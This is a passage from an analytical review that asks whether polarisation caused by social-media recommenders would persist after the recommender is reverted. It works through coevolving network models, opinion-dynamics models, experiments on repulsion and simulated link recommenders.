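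Some reported properties of these models resemble hysteresis but do not establish it. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) notes that the transition in Holme and Newman's model depends on the initial state. Absorbing states alone can cause this dependence, because a network that freezes retains traces of its initial state. *Fragmentation transition in a coevolving network with link-state dynamics* (2014) reports "bistability" in a related model, meaning that at some values of p a finite network may end up either connected or fragmented. The range of such values vanishes as the network grows.

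### Noise and ties that nobody can cut

Researchers have changed the rule in many ways. They have typically started from a randomly mixed network, held p fixed and recorded the outcome, without lowering p after the network had split. The effect of reverting in these variants therefore has to be inferred from their rules and equations.

In *Noise in Coevolving Networks*, Diakonova, Eguíluz and San Miguel (2014) let people occasionally pick an opinion at random, whatever their contacts think. Any amount of this noise, if it affects everyone, removes the absorbing state, because sooner or later someone inside a camp changes their mind and all their ties become cross ties. In simulations of 250 people with p = 0.8 and very little noise, the network kept splitting in two and joining up again. It spent more time in two pieces when there was less noise.

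In a very large network, the model's equation has only one steady value of ρ, the share of ties between people with different opinions, for each value of p, so hysteresis is impossible. If people have four ties each and pick a random opinion on 1% of their turns, ρ is about 30% at p = 0.2 and about 4% at p = 0.8. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 and then lowering it back to 0.2 would return ρ to about 30%.

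The result is different if only some people are noisy. When a fifth of the population chose opinions at random on every turn and p was 0.8, those people lost all their ties because they kept changing their minds. They might otherwise have connected the two frozen camps into which everyone else split. Noise therefore makes a split reversible only if it affects the committed members of each camp.

Even with noise, two camps can last while the rewiring that created them continues. González-Avella, Cosenza and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence and persistence of communities in coevolutionary networks*, found that a little noise can sustain separate communities and a diversity of opinions within a connected network of finite size. Such a network looks more like a real platform than two disconnected pieces do. But they found this persistence at a fixed setting, and a community that lasts under one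 recommender may still dissolve under another.

Ties that people will not cut, such as those to close family, also hinder a complete split. Jang, San Miguel and Min (2026), in *Localized active phase in the coevolving voter model with fixed links*, made a random share of ties permanent and found that even a small share raises the critical p. With four ties per person, their approximation puts it at 0.52 if no ties are permanent and at 0.65 if a fifth of them are. Once more than a third are permanent, these ties link a sizeable part of the population into one group that rewiring cannot break up, and disagreement can continue inside it. Smaller groups may still break away, so finite networks end up divided unevenly instead of into two equal halves.

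Permanent ties weaken the case for a lasting split in the same way as noise. The camps stay apart only if every tie between them disappears, and permanent ties can still link them when the recommender is reverted.

### Going with the majority

In the basic model, a person with one dissenting contact out of eight reacts to that contact on one turn in eight. Min and San Miguel (2017), in *Fragmentation transitions in a coevolving nonlinear voter model*, raised this fraction to a power. With an exponent of 2, the same person reacts on one turn in 64, so a lone dissenter has much less influence. With an exponent below 1, lone dissenters have more influence than in the basic model.

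Two fully separated camps are still an absorbing state for every exponent. The transition is continuous for exponents up to 1 and discontinuous for larger ones. With an exponent of 2 and eight ties per person, the simulated networks ended in consensus when p was below about 0.47 and in two camps when it was above.

This jump is a change in which of two absorbing states a mixed network falls into, and neither state has a tipping point. If someone raised p slowly, a single network would not make the jump, because once it had reached consensus at a low p it would contain no disagreement that could divide it. Lowering p also cannot reunite a network that has split at a high p, because no ties remain between the camps.

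An exponent of 2 might still produce real bistability, between a mixed or agreeing population and two camps that keep some ties to each other. Someone with eight ties who defects to the other camp because of their only contact there now disagrees with the other seven, and reacts on 49 turns in 64. Each of those seven old friends has one dissenting contact and reacts on one turn in 64. The defector is therefore seven times as likely to react as the seven friends together, whereas in the basic model the defector is only as likely to react as they are together. At low p, the defector usually reacts by returning to the old opinion.

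With a strong enough pull towards the majority, then, camps could withstand a few ties between them, which they can't do in the basic model. Min and San Miguel started their runs with the two opinions evenly and randomly mixed, so their results leave this possibility open. A direct test would start with two camps joined by a few ties, set p low, and see whether the ties between them multiply.

Raducha and San Miguel (2020), in *Emergence of complex structures from nonlinear interactions and noise in coevolving networks*, combined majority pull with noise. With an exponent of 0.5, 250 people and p = 0.46, they obtained two communities of opposite opinions joined by a few ties. At p = 0.1 and the same noise level, the opinions were well mixed. At one setting with an exponent of 2, the population spent time near consensus on each side and near an even balance. Bistability can produce this kind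 of multi-peaked distribution, but the peaks here correspond to consensus and balance, not to a mixed society and a polarised one.

### Friends of friends

The basic model lets people find a new contact anywhere in the population, so it leaves out triadic closure. *Transitivity reinforcement in the coevolving voter model* (2016) found that adding it changes the transitions and the end states.

Raducha, Min and San Miguel (2018), in *Coevolving nonlinear voter model with triadic closure*, allowed new ties only to friends of friends and also varied the exponent. When p was high enough, the network again split into two separate camps, whatever the exponent. With exponents below 1 and a lower p, the network "shattered", leaving about 60% of people with no ties and the rest in one group where both opinions survived. This state is metastable, and its lifetime grows exponentially with population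 size.

The review *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Group Interactions* (2023) describes two separated components turning into a shattered network as p decreases. This description makes sense as a comparison between separate runs at different values of p, and Raducha and colleagues did start every run from a new random network. Under the model's rules, lowering p cannot change a network that has already split, because without cross ties nobody copies or rewires.

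Meeting through friends would probably make it harder for the camps to reconnect on a real platform. If a few ties between the camps survived, new ones could form only near them. If none survived, even people who wanted a contact in the other camp would have no mutual friend to introduce them. A recommender that went back to suggesting friends of friends could therefore leave the camps apart even if it favoured neither side's opinions.

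### Adopting a behaviour for good

People adopt some behaviours only when enough of their contacts have. Min and San Miguel (2023), in *Threshold cascade dynamics on coevolving networks*, simulated 100,000 people with an average of three ties each. About 20 people had adopted a new behaviour at the start, and others adopted it if more than 18% of their contacts had. Meanwhile, people who had not adopted it dropped ties to adopters and formed ties with each other.

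With little rewiring, most of the population adopted the behaviour. Past a critical rate of rewiring, adopters ended up in many small, isolated clusters beside one large group of non-adopters. The split persists because the process stops once no ties join adopters to non-adopters and because the model assumes that adoption is permanent, not because the system is bistable. Slowing the rewiring afterwards would therefore neither restart the spread nor make anyone give up the behaviour.

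*Clustered marginalization of minorities during social transitions induced by co-evolution of behaviour* (Schleussner, Donges and colleagues, 2015) models smoking in a social network where people can both start and quit. As social norms gradually shifted against smoking over 1,000 steps, the share of smokers fell from about 50% to 10%. The remaining smokers formed clusters at the edge of the network, much as smokers had in a study of 12,067 residents of an American town. The model shows ties and behaviour affecting each other as social norms change, but testing for hysteresis would require shifting the norms back as well.

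### An epidemic with two stable states

One network model in which people cut ties shows clear bistability, but it models the spread of a disease. Gross, Dommar D'Lima and Blasius (2006), in *Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network*, simulated 100,000 people with an average of 20 ties each. Infected people can pass the disease to healthy contacts, recover at a constant rate, and can then catch it again. Healthy people also drop infected contacts and replace them with healthy ones.

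Rewiring has two opposing effects. It isolates the infected, which makes it harder for a new disease to spread. But it also gives healthy people more and more ties to each other, so if one of them becomes infected, many others are exposed. The second effect is weak when the disease is rare and strong when it is common. An established epidemic can therefore persist at an infection rate too low to start one.

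In one setting that Gross and colleagues simulated, at each step a tie between a healthy and an infected person has a 30% chance of rewiring, and an infected person has a 0.2% chance of recovering. To spread from a few cases, the disease needs an infection probability of about 0.015 per tie per step. At 0.008 it cannot get started, but an established epidemic continues. Solving their equations at 0.008 gives two stable states, one with about 99% of people infected and one with everyone healthy, and the border between them is at about 49% infected.

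*Simulation algorithms for Markovian and non-Markovian epidemics* (2023) reproduced the hysteresis loop by starting from a random network with 1% infected and from a heavily rewired network where the epidemic was already established. This corresponds to the last column of the up-and-down test. Shaw and Schwartz (2008), in *Fluctuating epidemics on adaptive networks*, also found two stable states when people became temporarily immune after recovering.

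The two states are a healthy population and a largely infected one, not a mixed network and a divided one. In the infected state, rewiring produces loosely connected clusters of healthy and infected people, but people constantly move between them as they catch the disease and recover. The network separated completely only when Gross and colleagues turned off both infection and recovery, and it was then frozen for the same reason as in the voter model.

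The disease model also treats its two conditions differently, while the voter model treats opinions alike. Do and Gross (2010) point out in *Contact processes and moment closure on adaptive networks* that people can pass on an infection but not good health. Recovery needs no contact, so it keeps producing new ties between the healthy and the infected, and the process never runs out of ties to act on.

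Bistability does not always depend on changing ties. In *Symmetry-Breaking and Hysteresis in a Duplex Voter Model*, Kluge and Kuehn (2026) modelled people who hold opinion A or B in each of two fixed networks, such as work and home. If holding B in one network makes people easier to convert to B in the other, there can be a range of settings where either opinion can take over both networks and stay there. The loop that keeps these states stable runs between the two networks, so it would not meet the fourth condition, which requires a loop between ties and opinions.

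Gross and colleagues suggest that their findings extend to information, opinions and beliefs. A rumour fits the model best, because people pass it on, forget it, and avoid those who repeat it. If a recommender helped a rumour become established, the rumour could survive a return to the old settings even though it could never have become established under them. That would be hysteresis in how many people believe the rumour, and it could occur without the population dividing into two lasting camps.

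## Opinion models in which polarisation itself shows hysteresis

In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) studied DeGroot's model, a standard one in which everyone repeatedly moves to a weighted average of their own opinion and their contacts' opinions. They proved that this averaging never increases the disagreement across ties, however strongly people prefer ties to their own side. Critics of recommenders often argue that people who hear mainly from like-minded others will drift towards extreme opinions, but this result shows that the drift does not follow from social influence alone.

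Something else has to push opinions apart, and one candidate is repulsion, in which people shift their opinions away from those they disagree with. Models with repulsion can show hysteresis in polarisation itself, so they are more relevant here than the 2006 model with its sparse and dense states. But the evidence that people respond to disagreement this way is weak.

### Why averaging does not polarise

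Dandekar and colleagues measure disagreement as the sum, over all ties, of the squared difference in opinion multiplied by the tie's weight. This total falls if one person moves to the average of their contacts while everyone else stays put. But everyone moves at once, so the total may not fall. For example, two friends at 0.3 and 0.7 who each adopt the other's opinion end up as far apart as before.

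The proof shows that nothing worse than such a swap can happen. Let m_i be how far person i moves, w_ij the weight of the tie between i and j, and r_i the total weight that i gives to all opinions, including their own. In one step, disagreement changes by

Σ w_ij (m_i − m_j)² − 2 Σ r_i m_i²

where the first sum runs over ties and the second over people. The second term is the reduction people achieve by moving towards their contacts, and the first is the possible damage from their contacts moving too. Since (m_i − m_j)² is never more than 2m_i² + 2m_j², the first term can at most cancel the second. In the swap, both are 0.64.

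This measure excludes pairs of people who have no tie to each other. Disagreement across the whole population can rise for a while, for instance when a celebrity wins over only their own followers. But averaging cannot turn a population of moderates into two camps of extremists, because an average always lies within the range of the opinions averaged.

### Reading evidence in one's own favour

The extra force that Dandekar and colleagues add is biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence for one's own view readily and to pick holes in evidence against it. Let x be a person's support for one side of an issue, from 0 to 1, and S the average support among their contacts. If people give no separate weight to their previous opinion, the new opinion x′ satisfies

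x′/(1 − x′) = [x/(1 − x)]^b × S/(1 − S)

With b = 0 this is plain averaging. The larger b is, the more a person's existing opinion colours what they hear.

Dandekar and colleagues solved this for two groups of equal size that start with mirror-image opinions on opposite sides, where everyone has h times as many ties within their own group as to the other. If b is at least 1, the groups move to opposite extremes. If b is below 1 but at least 2/(h + 1), they continue to disagree but stop short of the extremes. If b is below 2/(h + 1), both groups converge to the midpoint. With b = 0.5, for example, the groups settle at about 0.93 and 0.07 when h is 5, but both settle at 0.5 when h is 2.

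This is polarisation without hysteresis. If a recommender raised h from 2 to 5 and the company then put it back to 2, the two groups would meet in the middle again. With b of 1 or more, they would stay apart, but they would have separated even if h had stayed at 2 throughout.

A recommender can also supply the extra force itself. Dandekar and colleagues analysed simple algorithms that recommend red or blue books. One takes a short random walk from a user to one of their books, then to another owner of that book, then to one of that owner's books, which it recommends. It polarises only users who are biased towards accepting their majority colour. Another runs many such walks and recommends the book they reach most often. This polarises even unbiased users, because someone with 60% red books will always get a red recommendation.

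### Two parties and ten issues

Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021) asked in *Polarization and tipping points* whether polarisation reverses when its causes weaken. Their simulated population has 100 members, 50 in each of two parties, and party membership never changes. Each member also has a position on ten issues, from −1 to +1. These positions start out random and mostly moderate, with no difference between the parties.

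The distance between two members combines party and issues:

D = β × (party distance) + (1 − β) × (issue distance)

Party distance is 0 within a party and 1 across parties, and issue distance runs from 0 for full agreement to 1 for maximum disagreement. The weight β is the strength of party identity. At each step one member, chosen at random, reacts to another. The reaction is attraction with probability

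1/(1 + exp(10 × (D − (1 − α))))

and otherwise repulsion. Here α is intolerance, so 1 − α is the distance at which the two reactions are equally likely. A member who feels attraction closes part of the gap to the other on every issue, and closes a larger share of it when the two are already close overall. A member who feels repulsion covers part of the distance to the opposite extreme, and a larger share of it when the two are far apart.

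For example, two members of different parties might nearly agree, with an issue distance of 0.2. If intolerance is 0.3 and party identity is 0.5, D is 0.6 and they attract each other 73% of the time, compared with 99% without party identity. If the parties have already separated and the issue distance is 0.9, the two members attract each other only about 8% of the time. Removing party identity then raises this only to 12%, because their disagreement on the issues is enough to keep them apart.

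Macy and colleagues looked for hysteresis by starting some runs from random positions and others from complete polarisation. With intolerance at 0.1, they found a hysteresis loop in which polarisation rises abruptly when party identity passes an upper tipping point, and party identity must then fall far below that point before the parties come back together. With intolerance at 0.3, the upper tipping point is much lower, and even reducing party identity to zero does not restore the earlier state.

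At 0.3, the lower tipping point is in effect below zero, where party identity cannot go, so lowering party identity cannot reverse polarisation. The company would need to change something else. In the model, that could be intolerance, which produces its own hysteresis loops. With party identity at 0.3 or 0.5, polarisation recedes once intolerance drops far below the level at which polarisation took off. Stronger party identity narrows this loop but also moves its lower tipping point closer to zero, which makes recovery harder.

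The loops appear in both of the model's measures, the average difference between the parties and the spread of opinions on each issue. They also persist under changes to the number of issues and parties. When Macy and colleagues made the choice between attraction and repulsion much more random, polarisation weakened but did not disappear.

### A common threat

Macy and colleagues also simulated an external shock, such as a pandemic or a foreign attack, by adding an eleventh issue on which all 100 members fully agreed at first. They varied how much this issue counted towards the distance between members, and set intolerance and party identity both to 0.5.

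When the crisis had enough weight, it nearly always reunited the parties, even from near-complete polarisation. When it had too little, it almost never did, and the old disagreements spread to the new issue. At intermediate weights, the result depended on how polarised the members already were. At one setting in this range, the parties were as likely to reunite as not, and of two runs with identical parameters, one ended in agreement and the other in polarisation.

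*An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis* (Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) casts doubt on the assumption that a threat starts out as common ground. In the experiment, 1,670 American Republicans and Democrats read about foreign enemies, Fourth of July celebrations or ancient drawings. They then estimated how many recent immigrants had been to college, saw an estimate attributed to a member of the other party, and could revise their own. Republicans who had read about the enemies moved less towards the Democrat's estimate than Republicans who had read about the drawings. Democrats showed no significant difference. The threat thus made Republicans less open to the other side from the start, but this result does not show that it drove them further away.

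### No ties and no feed

The model of Macy and colleagues comes closer than the earlier ones to the pattern in question, since its two stable states are recognisable as a mixed population and two opposed camps. It still reveals little about the effect of a recommender, because members meet partners at random, regardless of party or opinion, and no tie forms or breaks. Macy and colleagues use "homophily" to mean attraction between similar opinions, not a tendency to form ties. The hysteresis comes from repulsion. Members' opinions determine whether they attract or repel each other, and this in turn changes their opinions.

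The model therefore does not meet the fourth condition, that a feedback loop between ties and opinions should keep both states stable. It also has no setting for a feed. Macy and colleagues limit the model to small, densely connected bodies such as a legislature, and leave open whether changes to Facebook's News Feed could reverse polarisation.

In a model with repulsion, a feed that favours similar users can produce less polarisation than a neutral one, contrary to the usual argument. In Araújo (2026), *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, people attract each other when their opinions are close, ignore each other at medium distances and repel each other when far apart. A neutral feed, which ignores opinions, drove everyone to the extremes, with an average distance from the centre of 1.00, the maximum. A feed that favoured similar users had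 reached only about 0.79 by the end of the same period, because it kept the camps from seeing each other. Replacing the similarity feed with the neutral one would thus have increased polarisation.

In Araújo's simplified version with two equal camps, the feed changes only how fast the camps separate. Once they are far enough apart, they would outlast any change of feed because nothing pulls them back together, not because each feed setting has both a mixed state and a divided one.

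### Users who choose where to post

Segregation can show hysteresis even if nobody changes their mind. Banisch, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *The social dilemma of online segregation*, simulated users with one of two fixed opinions who choose between several platforms, which could also be communities within one site. Users learn from experience which platform rewards them most. The reward has two parts, approval from people who agree and contact with a diversity of opinions:

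reward = (1 − μ) × approval + μ × diversity

Approval runs from −1, when everyone else on the platform disagrees with the user, to 1, when everyone agrees. Diversity runs from 0 on a one-sided platform to 1 on an evenly mixed one. The parameter μ represents how much users value diversity.

At μ = 0.7, a user gets a reward of 0.3 on a platform full of like-minded people and would get 0.7 on an evenly mixed one. But if everyone has already sorted themselves by opinion, no mixed platform exists, and a user who moves alone to the other side's platform gets −0.3. Nobody gains by moving first, even though everyone would prefer a mixed platform.

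A mixed platform can also last once it exists. In simulations by Banisch and colleagues at μ = 0.7, some runs ended with fully segregated platforms and others with one large mixed platform that attracted over 80% of users, alongside small one-sided ones. In a simplified version with two platforms, both outcomes are stable when μ is between 0.64 and 0.79. Simulations with five platforms and 1,000 users gave a similar range. Segregation lasted until μ reached about 0.76, and the large mixed platform survived until μ fell below about 0.6.

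Between these values, modest interventions can undo segregation. Opening a new platform about which users had no expectations lowered the value of μ needed for mixing by about 0.1. Banisch and colleagues then added a bonus of 0.05 to the reward on the new platform. Giving this bonus to everyone there lowered the threshold by only about another 0.02, but giving it only to whichever side was in the minority lowered it by about 0.08. Giving it to the minority for just the first 200 rounds, or only when the minority was clearly outnumbered, still lowered the threshold by 0.05. The second approach required only about a tenth of the total bonus.

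The temporary bonus works like the brief cut in fish numbers that cleared the water in the English gravel pit. It only has to move the system into the other stable state, and users then stay on the mixed platform because it rewards them more. This result is more hopeful than the irreversible loops of Macy and colleagues, and it does not require repulsion. If a real platform did show hysteresis, a well-aimed temporary measure might reduce polarisation even if restoring the old recommender could not.

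The model is also closer to a coevolving network, because users' choices determine who is on each platform, which in turn determines their choices. But it has no ties between individual users and no feed algorithm, and its opinions are fixed, so they cannot polarise. Banisch and colleagues acknowledge that the missing ties matter, since people who switch platforms usually cannot take their contacts with them. Losing contacts would presumably make segregation harder to undo.

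### Does disagreement repel people?

The hysteresis loops of Macy and colleagues require repulsion. If members only ignored those they disagreed with, nobody could move beyond the group's initial range of opinions, and a mostly moderate population could not split into two extreme camps.

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, tested for repulsion directly. They asked students in Groningen for their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, showed each of them one other person's opinion at a time, and asked again. Across 617 such exchanges, the more students had disagreed with the other person, the further they moved towards that person's opinion. In the fitted model, students who disagreed by 50 points moved about 10 points closer, and those who disagreed by 80 moved about 17. Students moved away on average only when they agreed almost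 completely to begin with.

In a second experiment, with 100 students, Takács and colleagues tried to make people dislike each other before they exchanged opinions. Some students learned that their partner had betrayed them in a game or had chosen to send them an insulting message. After seeing their partner's opinion, 8.7% moved away from it, compared with 7.4% in the exchanges without this treatment, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The treatment was mild, however, lowering the average liking score only from about 60 to 57 out of 100, and Takács and colleagues deliberately avoided mentioning groups. Their results are strong evidence against repulsion from disagreement alone, but much weaker evidence about committed partisans who know the other person's party.

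Araújo cites analyses of social networks over time that found repulsion, but describes the evidence overall as mixed. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* discusses a field experiment on Twitter in which Republicans who saw more liberal content became more conservative, but Democrats who saw conservative content did not move further left. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts this with a two-month experiment on Facebook, where news from the other side reduced affective polarisation. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found few signs of a boomerang effect, and *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable change in attitudes when users saw more from the other side. Repulsion may therefore occur in some groups and settings, but it does not seem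 to be a general response to disagreement.

Earlier studies may also have mistaken attraction to one's own side for repulsion from the other. Takács and colleagues point out that some of these studies showed participants their opponents' views together with more extreme views from their own side, so either set of views could have made participants more extreme.

*Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (Thompson, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of error. Suppose someone at 50 has three contacts, at 40, 90 and 95. They read only the post by the contact at 40 and move to 45. They have moved towards the one person they paid attention to, but a researcher who compares them with their contacts' average of 75 will record a move away. A general drift in public opinion can also make people appear to move away from their contacts.

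Thompson and colleagues fitted 15 datasets with models that allow for people attending to one contact at a time, or to none. Two of the datasets cover the US Senate and House of Representatives, the kind of body that Macy and colleagues had in mind. In the models that best fit these legislators, members influenced each other less the further apart their positions were, much as if they ignored distant colleagues. The fit suggests that indifference describes Congress better than repulsion does, though it cannot establish that members caused each other's positions to change. Indifference could keep two existing camps apart but could not create them.

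Polarisation may not require repulsion. *Differentiation without Distancing* explains how two camps can form when people mostly talk to those who agree with them and exchange arguments as well as opinions. Each conversation can give both people new reasons for a view they already share, so they become more extreme without reacting against anyone. *Opinion dynamics* describes an experiment that supports this explanation. Exchanging arguments is a more plausible way than repulsion for a feed of like-minded people to polarise its users, but this does not show that the camps would survive a return to the old feed.

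## How simulated recommenders enter these models

Most of the models described so far have no feed, only parameters that a feed might change. Applying them to a platform therefore requires some idea of how real recommenders select what users see, and which of their effects persist after a company changes them.

### How recommenders find similar users

The classic method is collaborative filtering, which recommends whatever similar users have liked. If two people have liked most of the same posts and one of them likes a new post, the other will probably see it too. The method doesn't need any information about the posts' content.

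Newer feeds compare users with posts directly. In the code that X (2026) published for its For You feed, one neural network turns a user's likes, replies and other actions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their interests. Another network produces an embedding for each post. The system multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists, adds the products and retrieves the posts with the highest totals. If each list had only two numbers, a user at (0.8, 0.1) would score 0.74 with a post at (0.9, 0.2) and 0.17 with a post at (0.1, 0.9). Meta's *SilverTorch* (2026) describes the same kind of search in the retrieval design that Meta has since replaced.

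X then adds recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another network predicts how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, follow its author, block its author and so on. X ranks the posts by a weighted sum of these predictions.

Link recommenders use similar data. According to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, candidates can include friends of friends and members of the same groups, and one ranking signal is the ratio of mutual friends to all friends. X's *Account Recommendations* describes how X finds candidates through data such as likes, reposts, profile views and address books, then ranks them by how likely the user is to follow and engage with them.

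These systems look for similar behaviour, and none of the descriptions mentions matching people by political opinion. People who behave similarly often hold similar opinions, but not always. Someone who spends their evenings arguing with opponents may well be shown more opponents. A simulated recommender that sorts users by opinion is therefore a simplification, and it probably sorts them more strongly than a real platform does.

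### What a change of feed leaves behind

X users can switch from For You to the Following timeline, which shows only posts from accounts they follow, newest first, as X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations* explains. The switch immediately changes what they see but not whom they follow, so a chronological feed can preserve the effects of the algorithm it replaced. For example, a user who found and followed twenty partisan accounts through For You will continue to see their posts in the Following timeline.

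Exposure and ties also affect each other while the algorithm is running. A feed that ranks posts partly by the chance that the user will follow the author is likely to create ties, which then affect later recommendations. X's *Communities Recommendations* describes embeddings calculated from who follows whom. X can use these to recommend posts similar to those of an account the user has just followed. According to Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system*, unfollowing an account on Instagram helps stop the system from suggesting similar ones.

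In most simulations, the recommender uses users' current opinions and ties but no record of their past clicks. That record would also persist after the recommender's code is changed, so these simulations may make polarisation look easier to reverse than it would be.

### Which parameter each recommender would move

| Recommender | What it changes directly | Parameter in the earlier models |
|---|---|---|
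| Suggests more accounts, whatever their views | Ties | The meeting rate η in the model of Ehrhardt and colleagues |
| Suggests accounts with similar opinions | Ties | The rewiring probability p in the adaptive voter model |
| Suggests friends of friends | Ties | The pool of possible new contacts, which shrinks from the whole population to a neighbourhood |
| Ranks posts by similarity to the user | Exposure | The ratio h of own-side to other-side contacts in the model of Dandekar and colleagues |
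| Shows posts from followed accounts in order of time | Exposure | None, because exposure depends only on ties |

These parameters correspond only loosely to what a recommender does. The rewiring probability p, for example, covers a person's whole reaction to disagreement. A list of suggested accounts makes it easier to find a like-minded contact, but the user still decides whether to drop the old one. Party identity and intolerance, which produced the hysteresis loops in Macy and colleagues' model, are traits of people, and a recommender could change them only indirectly.

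Five of the simulations that include a recommender are detailed enough to work through. None raises the recommender's setting, lets the network settle and then lowers the setting again, so the effect of reverting has to be inferred from the simulations' rules. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*. They count the freedom to change parameters among the advantages of simulation, but warn that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and may not reflect what happens on real platforms.

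One such assumption is that people change their opinions according to a formula. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) argues that formulas miss the effect of conversation, and uses language models as simulated users instead. Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, prefer simple rules because language models carry hidden biases from their training and do not reliably reproduce human decisions. Simple rules also often let researchers calculate the effects of reverting the recommender.

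### Matching users by opinion

Franco, Couto and colleagues simulated a link recommender that combines two kinds of similarity in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*. The probability that it suggests a particular stranger to a user is

ρ × H + (1 − ρ) × S

H is proportional to (distance between the two opinions)^(−β), and S is proportional to the number of mutual contacts raised to a separate power. The weight ρ (rho) sets how much opinions count compared with mutual contacts, and β sets how strongly the recommender favours people with similar opinions. At β = 1, someone half as far away in opinion is twice as likely to be recommended, and at β = 3, eight times as likely. A little noise gives every stranger some chance of being recommended.

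In each round, every user accepts one suggestion and drops a random existing contact. Then everyone's opinion changes:

new opinion = 0.99 × old opinion + 0.1 × average of tanh(0.3 × contact's opinion)

The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, which limits the influence of extreme contacts. Opinions fade towards zero unless contacts sustain them, and they cannot settle beyond −10 or 10. On a connected network whose ties are fixed or change at random, everyone ends up on the same side, close to one of those limits, so any lasting division is due to the recommender.

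Franco and colleagues first gave both kinds of similarity the same strength. When opinions counted for more than mutual contacts (ρ above 0.5), the outcome changed suddenly from consensus to two opposed camps as the strength passed about 1. The camps were roughly equal in size and usually had no ties between them. When mutual contacts counted for more, the change happened at a higher strength and produced one large majority and many small opposing groups.

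This threshold marks where a new population with random opinions starts to end up divided, which alone does not amount to hysteresis. Crossing it does not break up an existing consensus. Consensus is stable at every value of β because the recommender has no differences to sort by once everyone agrees.

The equations suggest that the divided state is also stable well below the threshold. Suppose ρ is 1, the network has split, and the company lowers β to 0.5. If people in the same camp typically differ by half a point, the camps settle about 13 points apart. The recommender is then √(13/0.5), or about 5, times as likely to suggest someone from the user's own camp as someone from the other, so about one new tie in six crosses between the camps. Two equal camps are stable in the opinion equation as long as fewer than about 27% of ties cross, so they should survive. In a new population, the same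 setting hardly sorts people, because someone half a point away is only twice as likely to be recommended as someone two points away.

A population that divided at β = 2 would thus stay divided at 0.5, although it would have reached consensus if β had been 0.5 from the start. This would be hysteresis in both opinions and ties, because the same β sorts people more strongly as their opinions move apart, and the sorting keeps their opinions apart. At β = 0, half of all new ties would link the two camps and the camps would merge, so the threshold for merging should lie between 0 and 0.5.

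This calculation treats every member of a camp as average, so a simulation could give a different limit. But Franco and colleagues' results for strong opinion matching (β = 4) agree with the calculation. When the power applied to mutual contacts is close to zero, S suggests people almost at random, so about half of its suggestions cross between the camps. With a 27% limit, the camps should then give way to consensus once ρ falls below about 0.47, and in the simulations they did so below about 0.5.

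With ρ between 0.5 and 0.75, the two camps stayed connected and their opinions were less extreme. At ρ = 0.6, the opinion equation gives values of about −5.6 and 5.6 for the two camps. Franco and colleagues conclude that giving mutual contacts a small role can prevent fragmentation and moderate opinions. But opinions were least extreme when the power applied to mutual contacts was below 0.4, where the suggestions are close to random. Some of the benefit may therefore come from meeting strangers, and adding a few random accounts to a platform's suggestions might have much the same effect.

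### Suggesting only friends of friends

Veider and colleagues found that friend-of-friend suggestions break a network into many pieces. They used a version of the adaptive voter model in which users can move any tie, even one to somebody they agree with. With global rewiring, the new contact can be anyone who agrees with the user, while local rewiring also requires the new contact to be a contact of a contact, as in a typical list of suggested friends. Most of their simulations had 100 users with an average of four ties each, and they ran each setting 500 times.

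Global rewiring produced the usual sharp transition to two camps. With local rewiring, the largest connected group shrank smoothly as p rose, leaving many small groups, each with a single opinion, and many people with no ties. In networks that were initially tightly clustered, the most common group size was about 8% of the population. The two opinions were also more evenly balanced than with global rewiring, where one side more often dominated.

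This seems to contradict Franco and colleagues, who found that mutual contacts helped to hold the network together. The results probably differ because their recommender sometimes suggests people with no mutual contacts, and does so often when the power applied to mutual contacts is low. Local rewiring never suggests such people, so a group that loses its last tie to the rest of the network cannot form another.

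Local rewiring therefore has no sharp threshold, and the fragments are absorbing states, not one of two stable states. Reverting would still have some effect. Suppose a platform replaced an unrestricted search for like-minded people with friend-of-friend suggestions, then brought the search back. Since users could move any tie, fragments that shared an opinion would join up, leaving two large camps with opposite opinions instead of many small groups.

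### The same recommender on different networks

*The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which a recommender's effect depended on the network it was added to. Each network had 400 users and about 5,500 ties, but the networks differed in how far users shared their community's opinion and how separate the communities were. Three of the four recommenders used only the network, including a version of the algorithm behind Twitter's Who to Follow, and the fourth matched users by opinion. Cinus and colleagues compared each recommender with runs that had no recommender and no changes to ties.

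All four recommenders made users' contacts more like-minded when most people already shared their community's opinion but many ties still linked the communities. For example, under personalised PageRank, one of the network-based recommenders, the correlation between a user's opinion and the average opinion of the accounts they follow rose by 0.08 in such a network, but did not change in a similar network whose communities were almost completely separate. In other networks with separate communities, however, personalised PageRank and the Who to Follow algorithm made users' contacts much less like-minded, because they could suggest distant users.

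The way users dropped old contacts mattered much more. In the main simulations, anyone who accepted a suggestion dropped a random contact. When users tended to drop the contacts they disagreed with most, the rise was 0.76 instead of 0.08. If real users behave like this, a platform that fixes its suggestions would remove only a small part of what segregates the network. Polarisation could then persist without hysteresis, because people would keep unfollowing those they disagree with.

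The simulations don't test for hysteresis. They compare runs with and without a recommender, so they can't identify a threshold in its strength. Different starting networks lead to different results, but this doesn't establish two stable states, because people in the main opinion model ignore anyone whose opinion is more than 0.2 away on a scale from 0 to 1. Clusters further apart than that stay separate permanently. Cinus and colleagues also stop the recommender about halfway through each run, but only opinions can change after that, so the old ties can't re-form.

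### When the feed supplies the new ties

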